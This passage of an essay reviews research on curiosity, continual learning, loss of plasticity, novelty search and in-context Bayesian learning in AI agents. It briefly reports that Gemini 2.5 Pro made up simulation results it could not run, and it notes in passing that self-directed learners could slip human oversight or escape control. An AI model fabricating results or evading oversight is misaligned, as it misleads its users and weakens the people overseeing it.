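Of the designs that Dupoux, Silver and Sutton propose, Sutton's gives the agent the most control over what it learns to do. But the agent ranks its features and practises the highest-ranked ones because they help it plan for reward, so it may learn to heat the kettle without any interest in how kettles work.

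In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed say they are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake" because, on their hypothesis, no simulator can match the complexity of the world.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Developers can't make a network learn constantly just by leaving the training program running. The best-known evidence for this is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. Loss of plasticity means that a network becomes worse at learning new things. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it already knew.

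The experimenters used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. They trained a network to tell two categories apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. The tasks were about equally hard, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have done equally well throughout. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model.

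They found the same problem in a simulated four-legged robot when they changed the friction of the ground every two million steps. In another test, an image classifier learned 100 categories, five at a time. By the end, its accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

Part of the explanation is that a new network starts with random weights, so its units respond to many different things. Training reduces this variety, as some units stop responding to anything and others become redundant. The weights also grow so large that they are slow to change.

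The remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps ordinary gradient descent and adds a small, steady supply of new random units. It gives each unit $i$ a running usefulness score:

$$u_i\leftarrow \rho\,u_i+(1-\rho)\,\lvert h_i\rvert\sum_k\lvert w_{ik}\rvert$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ are the weights on its outgoing connections, and $\rho$ is slightly below 1. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. Every so often, the algorithm resets a low-scoring unit by giving it random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes at first. New units get a grace period before they can be replaced. With this addition, the network kept its accuracy through thousands of tasks.

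Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough for lasting learning, but others found that more ordinary measures help a lot. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, also from 2024, Clare Lyle and colleagues trace the problem to several independent causes. They report that layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, works very well combined with weight decay, which keeps weights small. Language model developers commonly use both. In a 2025 follow-up, members of Sutton's group found that resetting single weights worked better than resetting whole units in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation.

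So freezing weights has a technical justification as well as a commercial one, because a network that keeps training can deteriorate. But the known remedies are modest additions to standard training, which counts against the claim that lifelong learning needs different tools. Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The photograph experiment doesn't show that, because it tested the network only on its current pair, not on earlier ones.

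### Whether the recipe is running out

Part of the case against the recipe is that it may not keep producing progress. Dupoux and colleagues note that even some of the people who built large language models suspect diminishing returns, and Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was slowing.

This was a fair description of OpenAI, at least, when Silver and Sutton wrote it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training.

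Then pretraining loss began to fall faster. This loss is the average surprisal of each token in text the model has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures for it in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses were calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

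The reason for the change is less certain. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes it to OpenAI solving its pretraining problems and applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast rate may not last. The figures also come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. But if the improvement is real, pretraining could still improve models more than its critics thought.

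The recipe's results also count against a criticism Sutton made in June 2026. According to The Decoder, he argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output. But as gw mentions, an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This result is less of a problem for Silver and Sutton's joint essay, where they claim only that imitating people is not enough. They count practice with a proof checker as experience, and today's recipe can include that kind of practice.

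None of this shows that models trained by the recipe seek to learn. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models too, and notes that loss measures only how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. People chose that text, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate how much the choice matters. They trained small models on combinations of each year's best public dataset and best public training method from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Some of the gain from data came from collecting more widely, but much of the work was selection and cleaning, which Dupoux and colleagues say a learner should do for itself.

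### Repairs from within

Developers may not have to abandon the recipe to get weights that change after training. One approach is test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on each problem before answering it. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tried this on ARC, a benchmark of visual puzzles that each show a few examples of a hidden rule. Their program made variations of a puzzle's examples and trained the model on them. Accuracy rose as much as sixfold, and a model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public validation puzzles. But each set of weight changes applied to only one puzzle, so the model didn't carry over what it learned to the next.

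*Self-Adapting Language Models*, published in 2025 by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, describes SEAL, a method in which the changes to a model's weights persist. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes, and trains on them. The experimenters then remove the passage and ask questions about it, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for notes that led to better answers. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage itself and 47% after training on its own notes, slightly more than with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But as the model studied one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

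Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google go further in *Nested Learning*, also from 2025. They treat a network as a set of learning processes nested inside one another. Some parts change every few tokens and others only rarely, so there is no sharp line between training a model and using it.

Dupoux and colleagues call test-time training and similar methods "minor variations over an overall rigid system", compared with children, who learn a whole language after "deployment". That seems harsh on *Nested Learning*, which removes the separation between training and deployment that they object to. The criticism is fairer when applied to who directs the learning. A SEAL model decides how to study a passage, but people give it the passage. In test-time training, people choose the puzzle and the program that varies it.

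### Learning without looking

Critics of the train-then-freeze recipe are right that a curious agent needs some way to keep what it finds. The obvious way is to update its weights, though notes and context might do instead. But an agent can learn continually without seeking out new information. A recommendation system that retrains every night on the day's clicks can keep improving its predictions without ever showing a film just to find out who would like it.

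Ending the freeze would therefore let a system keep learning, but the system would still need a motive to learn. Dupoux and colleagues would build the motive into System M, while Silver and Sutton expect it to follow from distant rewards. Both proposals depend on ideas from the two views that keep the train-then-freeze recipe. A lifelong learner has more time to use what it learns, which makes either kind of motive more worthwhile.

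Continual learning also makes the agent harder to supervise. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and a system that ran its own training would move in that direction. Silver and Sutton accept that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, but argue that an agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour worries people and change it, which a fixed system can't do. They add that physical experience may slow self-improvement because it takes time; even a drug designed by AI has to go through trials. This delay would matter much less for an agent that learns by writing programs or proving theorems.

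## The view that optimising a fixed objective is itself the obstacle

Silver and Sutton want to change where an agent's rewards come from, and Dupoux and colleagues want to change who runs its training, but both proposals still have some process maximise an objective. More radical critics think the objective is the problem. Some argue that aiming at an ambitious discovery is a poor way to reach it, and others argue that learning shouldn't end in a solution. A third group thinks a machine can't want to learn unless something is at stake for it. These arguments are more fundamental than the complaint about frozen weights, but it is less clear that they count against deep learning.

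### Stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the example of a Chinese finger trap. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like a step backwards because you're trying to pull them out. A search that rewards only movement towards the goal would reject that push. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive, and they think ambitious problems usually are. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a search can learn from whether it seems to be getting closer. Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, for example, but the inventors of the vacuum tube weren't trying to build a computer.

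Their alternative, novelty search, is a change to evolutionary algorithms. These keep a population of candidates, here small neural networks, and make altered copies of the ones that score best. The score normally measures closeness to the objective. In novelty search, it measures how much a candidate's behaviour $x$ differs from the $k$ most similar behaviours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, in the current population and an archive of earlier novelties:

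$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

If $k$ is 3 and the nearest behaviours are at distances 4, 5 and 6, the score is 5. A candidate that does what dozens have done before scores close to 0.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on networks controlling a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had a limited time to reach a goal, and several dead ends led close to it. The ordinary search scored each network by how near the robot finished to the goal. Novelty search treated the robot's final position as its behaviour and rewarded finishing somewhere new. On the easier of two mazes, novelty search tried about 18,000 networks on average before one reached the goal, while the ordinary search tried about 56,000. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the ordinary search in 3. The ordinary search kept refining networks whose robots got stuck in the dead ends,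 whereas under novelty search, finishing in a dead end stopped earning a reward once a few robots had finished there.

Novelty search works when the range of possible behaviours is limited. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, it rarely found the goal and had no significant advantage. People also have to choose how to measure behaviour. Final position is an obvious choice in a maze, but chemistry experiments can differ in endless ways, most of them unimportant.

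Novelty is also an objective, since the algorithm maximises a number, but its score doesn't specify a destination, and the same behaviour scores lower as the archive fills up. The same is true of rewards for prediction error and learning progress. So the maze result counts against rewarding closeness to a distant goal, and it gives some support to the optimists who want to reward learning instead.

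It also bears on whether ordinary rewards produce a drive to learn. *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* describes agents evolving in a T-shaped maze where the reward sometimes moves from one arm to the other. An agent that always turns left still finds the reward about half the time, and one that learns badly may do worse. Evolution that selects for score therefore tends to settle on fixed habits. Novelty search did significantly better, because an agent that learns behaves differently from one that doesn't. But ordinary rewards don't always lead to fixed habits, since RL² and AdA learned to explore through gradient descent on such rewards.

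### Two networks that draw the same skull

An objective may also do harm when the search reaches it. Kumar, Clune and colleagues make this case in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small neural network drew each image by computing every pixel's colour from its position. Visitors saw 15 images, picked the ones they liked, and got altered copies to choose from. The site set no target, but one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

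Kumar and colleagues, who include Lehman and Stanley, converted the skull's network into an equivalent one with regular layers. They then trained a network with the same layout, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their internal units compute very different things. Because the inputs are just positions, what each unit computes can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures show left-right symmetry in the early layers, which the later layers reuse, whereas in the trained network they are a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output.

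Changing one weight at a time shows the same contrast. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while doing so in the trained network distorts the picture without any recognisable meaning. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other.

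Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains the difference. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th rounds of breeding, long before anything looked like a skull, so every later feature built on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimised for the final picture from the start. They suspect that language models have a similar problem because they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Most children learning to count would find calculus boring or incomprehensible and ignore it. A learner that chose its material by its own learning progress would do the same, so this diagnosis supports giving models some choice in what they study.

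These networks are very different from a language model, though. Each one draws a single picture and was trained on every pixel of it, so the comparison can't show how either kind would handle new inputs. It also covers only a few pictures. The bred networks had other advantages too, since they started small and grew, and the people selecting them liked symmetry. An older experiment by Brian Woolley and Stanley helps separate the causes. When the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, it produced more bloated networks than the originals. This suggests that the problem comes more from the objective than from gradient descent.

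The paper's evidence about large models is mostly a set of odd failures. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, but Kumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle whether it has one procedure for adding or just more fixes for particular cases. They expect fracture to be worst where data is scarce, including at the frontier of research, where people would most like a curious machine to work.

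Some of the same researchers have since found a remedy within deep learning. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second, small network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the main network's units. The main network then minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is its ordinary error, $\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$ is the error of the reconstruction, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the main network has a reason to use them. The second network trains only on the activity it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular patterns instead of putting pressure on the main network to drop them.

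With this extra term, a network that learned to draw a butterfly developed visibly more regular patterns. Sheppard and colleagues also trained a small network, built like a language model, on division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic. Such a network memorises its training examples quickly but takes much longer to get new ones right. The fastest version of the method cut the typical time to reach that point from 98,000 training steps to 8,000. They conclude that the problem has a simple solution that "does not require discarding gradient descent".

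The tests used only small models, and the evidence on large ones is mixed. Researchers have found orderly internal patterns in language models for counting, colours and days of the week. But Sheppard and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when its prompts were changed without affecting their meaning.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, changed the network instead of the objective. They repeatedly removed units that duplicated others and retrained the rest, which in one case cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343. They scored the networks by altering each weight slightly and using an image-reading model to check whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. Networks pruned this way scored above zero, while those pruned to the same number of weights by three standard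 methods scored zero. The result also depended heavily on the number of layers, and the best number differed from picture to picture. So gradient descent can find orderly networks even when the objective is a fixed picture, but it needs help.

### Learning without an endpoint

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan object to the habit of treating a solution as the end of learning, which makes an algorithm that converges quickly look better than one that keeps adapting. They don't claim that objectives mislead a search.

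*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Abel, André Barreto and colleagues, gives a formal alternative. It starts from a set of basic behaviours, $\Lambda_B$, such as all the policies that a network can represent with fixed weights. A learning agent $\lambda$ uses the history so far to choose which of these to follow next. It has stopped learning if, from some point on, it follows a single basic behaviour whatever happens. Let $v(\lambda,e)$ measure how well the agent does in environment $e$. The problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if

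$$\lambda^*\in\arg\max_{\lambda}v(\lambda,e)\;\Rightarrow\;\lambda^*\text{ never settles on one member of }\Lambda_B$$

In other words, the best agents never stop learning.

Suppose one of two slot machines pays 1 and the other pays 0, and after each pull there is a one in ten chance that they swap. The basic behaviours are "always pull left" and "always pull right". An agent that settles on either earns 0.5 per pull in the long run. An agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss earns 0.9, because it chooses the machine that pays 1 unless the two have just swapped. No agent that settles on one behaviour can match this, so the problem is continual.

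But the answer depends on what counts as a basic behaviour. If the set also includes the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss", an agent that follows this rule forever has settled, even though it pulls the same levers as before. So two people can agree about everything an agent does and still disagree about whether it is learning.

The definition leaves most of the existing approach in place. It still has a quantity to maximise, $v$, and the agent can be a neural network trained by gradient descent. It doesn't require curiosity either, since the agent at the slot machines gets its information from pulls it would make for the money anyway. But the definition conflicts with the assumption that a good agent eventually has nothing left to learn, and therefore with the practice of training an agent and then freezing it.

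*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its later actions, measured in bits. Empowerment measures influence in the other direction, from actions to later observations, so an agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment over the agent. Plasticity in this sense is a property of the agent's behaviour, whereas Dohare and colleagues measured loss of plasticity through a network's accuracy on new tasks.

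They also prove that an agent can't always maximise both its influence on its environment and its environment's influence on it. For example, an agent might have one switch and a view of one lamp. If the agent flips the switch at random and the switch controls the lamp, one bit of influence per step runs from agent to lamp. If the lamp blinks at random and the agent copies it with the switch, one bit per step runs from lamp to agent. The two influences can't add up to more than one bit per step, because the switch has only two positions.

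Plasticity is necessary for learning, but it would make a poor objective because it measures how much experience affects the agent, whether or not the agent learns anything from it. The agent that copies a random lamp has maximal plasticity and learns nothing, which is another case of the noisy TV problem.

### Something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that living things care about events because they can die. A body has to keep its temperature, energy and chemistry within limits, so events can be good or bad for it. They propose building robots that are made of soft, vulnerable materials and can sense their own condition. If they are right, a language model has no reason of its own to find anything out, because nothing it could learn would help or hurt it.

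One reply is that a reward can represent stakes. In Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's 2014 model, an animal's reward is how much closer it gets to a healthy state. Similarly, a robot whose battery should be full would earn 20 points for charging it from 60% to 80%. An ordinary reinforcement learner can maximise that reward. Defenders of the stakes argument can answer that the points are just numbers, and that an engineer could make draining the battery rewarding by changing a minus sign, whereas nobody can make starvation good for an animal that way. But the objection is then about whether the machine's concern is real rather than about what the machine would do.

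Children also seem to count against the claim that curiosity needs immediate stakes. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes childhood as a protected period in which people try out a wide range of ideas, including unlikely ones, before they have to plan for particular goals. Children can play because adults deal with food and danger. A child playing with blocks has very little to lose, even though children's curiosity may have evolved because it aids survival.

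Gopnik does think children can do something that current AI can't. Her essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (The Humanist Review, 2026) tells three stories about intelligence, featuring a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. She explained the first two in a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation. She thinks the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and gets out of control, is the wrong picture of today's AI. In the stone soup story, travellers promise to make soup from stones, and villagers improve it by adding carrots, onions and chicken. Gopnik thinks large models similarly get their power from what millions of people have put into them. She calls them a cultural technology, like printing or libraries.

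In the same talk, Gopnik said four-year-olds are very good at thinking of something new and large models are "terrible" at it. Her claim about models is hard to maintain given a result reported in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) report that GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics, though they think it did so by extending a pattern it had spotted and not by breaking with existing ideas. Gopnik's other point holds up better. Asked what would change her mind, she described a system that explores the external world by itself and changes what it thinks as a result. This closely resembles the second and third commitments of Amayuelas and colleagues, which require an agent to improve its predictions through what it observes and to choose its actions for that purpose. Her criterion requires neither feelings nor a body that can die, so a neural network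 could meet it.

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish functionalist creativity, which people can judge from the product, from ontological creativity, which depends on the process and the person behind it. They find that language-model agents have some functionalist creativity but not ontological creativity, because the agents work only on problems that come from outside, their experiences do not change the underlying model, and they have no intentions or personality.

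Franceschelli and Musolesi call existing curiosity rewards "an approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation". In their view, these rewards only push an agent towards solutions with useful properties, such as covering unexplored ground. Intrinsic motivation in psychology is an interest in the task itself, which may lead a person to choose a different task or make the current one more enjoyable.

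The functional reply is that a drive is whatever reliably steers behaviour towards learning. BOLD's *What AI researchers can learn from children's learning* takes roughly this approach, treating curiosity and the wish for control as drives that engineers can build into an algorithm. It reports that agents with such drives learn faster and solve a wider range of problems. Much of what Franceschelli and Musolesi find missing is also behaviour. A system can choose its own task, change it when it gets too easy, and use past results to decide what to do next. The robot that learned to move a ball with a toy crane already did some of this, within a set of goals that people had provided.

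The reply needs a qualification, because "reliably steers" is too broad. A program that feeds a model a new web page every minute steers it towards learning, but would continue unchanged if the model had stopped improving. A drive to learn should at least respond to how much there is to learn, so that the system moves on when it has exhausted a subject or the subject turns out to be noise.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about experience. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that an intrinsically motivated action should feel like one's own, and they connect the gaps in current agents with a lack of consciousness. No behaviour could prove that a machine has this feeling. Researchers can't check for it directly in infants or starlings either, but they still study curiosity in both by watching what they choose. If consciousness is necessary, its absence is a reason to doubt any machine, whether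 or not it uses deep learning.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also doubt that developers should want authentic motivation. A system that reframed problems to make them more challenging could be useful in research, but one that followed its own enjoyment might pick useless tasks or escape human control. They recommend working on functionalist creativity, for which synthetic motivation may be good enough.

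## Does learning with frozen weights count?

Franceschelli and Musolesi criticize today's agents because experience doesn't change the underlying model. Amayuelas and colleagues make a more technical argument that a language model with frozen weights is a fixed map from context to output, because the same context always produces the same probabilities for the next token.

The usual ways of making a model with frozen weights explore don't change how it maps context to token probabilities. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens come up more often during sampling. Tree search generates several continuations and follows the promising ones. Retrieval adds documents to the context, and when an agent acts and reads the result, that also just adds text. Amayuelas and colleagues call this interaction-level exploration. They contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which the agent's model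 of its environment changes and its predictions improve. They argue that current agents only sample from a fixed distribution, and that this isn't enough for curiosity.

### Unusual answers and stored lessons

Amayuelas and colleagues apply this argument to several systems whose designers describe them in the language of curiosity or exploration. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained language models on maths problems with checkable answers. Besides the reward for a correct answer, the model earned a bonus for writing something it considered improbable:

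$$B(q,o)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is the model's response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gave each token. With base-2 logarithms, the bonus is 1 bit if each token had a probability of one half and 3 bits if each had a probability of one eighth. Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, so that being unusual can't outweigh being correct. The bonus most strongly reinforces unusual correct answers and discourages confident mistakes. The full method raised scores on AIME, a difficult American maths contest, by about 3 points.

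This bonus is surprisal, computed on the model's own words. The bonus for a given response would be the same however the outside world reacted, so it fails the first commitment, which requires predictions about the environment. That criticism is fair, but Dai and colleagues also use a second bonus, which Amayuelas and colleagues don't discuss. Several estimators predict how much reward a partly written answer will earn, and the model gets a bonus where they disagree. This comes closer to the first commitment, because the predictions concern the answer checker, which is outside the model, and the disagreement shrinks with experience. Still, both bonuses operate only during training, and neither gives the finished model a reason to look for anything.

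Amayuelas and colleagues argue that what passes for adaptation in other systems is only memory. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a language model with frozen weights write a short reflection after each failed attempt and read it before the next. With this method, an agent completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. In a question-answering test, adding the reflections raised the score by 8 percentage points more than rereading the previous attempt alone.

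*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out, and revises the program after errors such as a missing ingredient. Once another instance of GPT-4 confirms that the task is complete, the agent adds the program to a library of skills. The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as comparable agents.

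The experimenters then emptied its inventory, moved it to a new world and set it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. With its library, it completed every task in all three attempts, averaging about 20 rounds. Without the library, it took between 26 and 36 rounds and failed one attempt. The library also helped a simpler agent that had completed none of the tasks without it.

Neither system scores its own predictions about the environment, so neither has a signal for where those predictions could improve. Amayuelas and colleagues say that task reward and stored text drive the agents' choices instead. This fits Reflexion better than Voyager. Voyager receives no task score while it explores. Wang and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to aim at "discovering as many diverse things as possible" without choosing tasks that are too hard, and they compare this to novelty search. The programs Voyager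 keeps also contain knowledge about the game, such as what a stone shovel requires.

Voyager therefore has a rough objective to seek learning, written in English and judged by GPT-4. When GPT-4 proposes a task, it might be estimating what the agent could learn, or it might be repeating a typical player's progress from its training data. So it is unclear whether Voyager is curious, as it was for AdA.

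### Predictions that improve without new weights

The main counterargument is that a model with frozen weights can still make better predictions as its input grows. Suppose a model has trained on many stories about box L, whose coin always lands the same way within a story. At the start of a new story, the model gives heads a probability of one half. After a sentence reporting that the coin showed heads, it gives heads a probability close to 1 for the next look. The observation has improved the prediction without changing the weights.

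In the ideal case this is Bayesian updating. With $h_t$ as everything the agent has seen and done and $\theta$ as the fixed facts about the environment, the prediction is

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t)=\int p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid h_t)\,d\theta$$

Each hypothesis about $\theta$ makes its own prediction, and the history determines how much weight that prediction gets. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that next-token training teaches models to weight hypotheses this way. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what the document is about, and it can use the same ability to infer what the examples in a prompt have in common. They prove that this inference works for a simplified kind of training text, even when the prompts don't resemble that text.

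*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into two parts. One is the model's distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the other is uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have, which shrinks as the context gets longer.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner is itself a fixed map from histories to predictions, because its initial beliefs and Bayes' rule determine what it will predict after every possible history. If a fixed map couldn't learn, then neither could the hypothetical knowledge-seeking agents with unlimited computing power, which learn as well as anything can. So the fact that an agent is a fixed map doesn't show that it isn't learning.

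Adding context to a network's input can also have the same effect as changing the function it computes. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which gathers information from the context, followed by a small ordinary network. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that running a block with some context gives the same output as running it without that context after a small change to the ordinary network's weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and checks it on multi-layer transformers that worked out unfamiliar linear functions from examples. But the equivalent weight change only describes the computation. The network doesn't store it, and it disappears when the text leaves the context.

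How closely real language models follow Bayes' rule depends on how researchers test them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They told each model the exact probabilities governing a world and asked it how likely each class was after every result. By the end, models that answered immediately gave the right class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did.

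When the models could reason in writing before answering, their answers were almost exact, and one model matched the ideal agent throughout. In a harder version, where the probabilities had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but made up the results when it couldn't run one. With access to Python, it wrote the simulation and matched the ideal agent.

These models knew the rules of their world, but in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) tested models that had to infer a rule. They listed all 86 million valid programs up to a certain length in a tiny programming language and gave shorter programs more weight, which let them calculate the exact Bayesian prediction after any set of examples. The models answered up to 92% of questions correctly. Yet in 45 of 46 cases,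 their probabilities were further from the Bayesian ones than those of someone pressing keys at random. As the models saw more examples, they lost one correct answer for every two they gained.

Some of that gap may reflect reasonable disagreement about which rules are likely, because nobody told the models that shorter programs had more weight. But a model can often get the answer right while its probabilities are poor, and a curiosity reward depends on the probabilities.

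### What in-context learning leaves out

Amayuelas and colleagues accept much of this argument. They agree that in-context learning can satisfy their first two commitments, because the model predicts its environment and uses observations to improve those predictions. But they deny that it satisfies the third and fourth by itself. A model can get better at predicting without choosing actions for that purpose, and it loses whatever it has learned when the text is gone. They add that prompting or sampling differently can't fix either failure.

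They cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that agents don't use what they see. The study put complete, clearly labelled solutions in agents' working environments. On a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In another set of tasks, involving everyday apps, the documentation described a command that returns the full solution. Agents saw this description in over 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%.

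This is a striking failure to follow up on something unexpected, though an agent might also leave a file called "solution" alone because using it looks like cheating. The study tested three models from 2025, and their behaviour could be changed without updating their weights. When one model reasoned for longer, it used the solution in 37% of command-line runs, up from 11%. Telling agents to investigate every file they discovered also helped, although they still ignored the solution in most runs. So the claim that prompting can't help seems too strong for the third commitment, even if prompting alone hasn't solved the problem.

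Amayuelas and colleagues also credit WorldLLM with the first four commitments, although its language model never changes. So by their standard, a system with frozen weights can have the task-driven form of curiosity. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much developers have to build around the model, as they did with WorldLLM's separate explorer.

### A reward from a frozen learner

Elmoznino and colleagues study whether predictions from a frozen model are enough to calculate a good curiosity reward. If they are, developers could reward learning progress without retraining a world model after every observation.

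Their set-up has two networks. They train the first, a sequence model $\rho$, on records of agents acting at random in many environments, each with its own hidden facts $\theta$, until it can predict what comes next in a new environment from the history in its context. Then they freeze it. They use reinforcement learning to train the second network, the policy, to explore. RL² learned to explore slot machines in a similar way, but here the reward comes from $\rho$'s predictions instead of from a task.

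The reward they propose asks how much an observation helps with everything that follows. For the observation $s_t$ in an episode of $T$ steps, it is

$$r_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\Big[\log\rho(s_k\mid h_{k-1})-\log\rho(s_k\mid h_{k-1}\text{ with }s_t\text{ hidden})\Big]$$

The sequence model predicts each later observation twice, once from the full history and once with $s_t$ masked. The difference shows how much $s_t$ improved the prediction. The model doesn't need retraining, because masking an observation only changes the input.

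Suppose an agent opens box L twice. $\rho$ gives the second outcome a probability of 1 if the first look is in its context and one half if it isn't, so the reward for the first look is 1 bit, which equals its information gain. If the agent opens L once and then only looks at the randomly tossed coin in box N, the reward for the look into L is zero, because no later observation depends on what is in L. Looking into N is never rewarded, so this reward avoids the simplest form of the noisy TV problem.

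### Why the reward is biased in general

The boxes are an easy case, because what the agent sees in one look has no direct effect on what it sees in the next. In most environments the present state affects the next one. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the expected reward is then

$$\underbrace{I(s_t;\theta\mid h_{t-1})}_{\text{information gain}}+\underbrace{I(s_t;s_{t+1}\mid\theta,h_{t-1},a_t)}_{\text{carry-over}}-\underbrace{I(s_t;\theta\mid h_{t-1},a_{t:T-1},s_{t+1:T})}_{\text{not revealed later}}$$

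The last term is the part of the information that later observations don't also provide. It was the full bit when the agent opened L only once, and it shrinks to zero in long episodes if the agent eventually learns $\theta$. The middle term, which they call abductive, doesn't shrink, because seeing the present state helps predict the next one even when the agent has nothing left to learn about the rules.

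For example, a lamp might switch between on and off with a known probability of 0.1 at each step. Because the probability is already known, information gain is zero. But if the lamp was on at the previous step and the agent misses the present observation, it can predict the next state with only 82% confidence, compared with 90% if it sees the lamp now. The agent therefore gets an average reward of about 0.21 bits per observation for as long as it keeps watching. It gets no reward for watching a lamp that switches with probability 0.5, since the present state doesn't help predict the next. So pure static brings no reward, but slowly changing randomness could still hold an agent's attention.

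A better formula can't fully remove this problem. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any reward that can be calculated from finitely many of $\rho$'s predictions over a finite episode, there is an environment in which the reward's expected value differs from information gain. This holds even if $\rho$ is a perfect Bayesian predictor.

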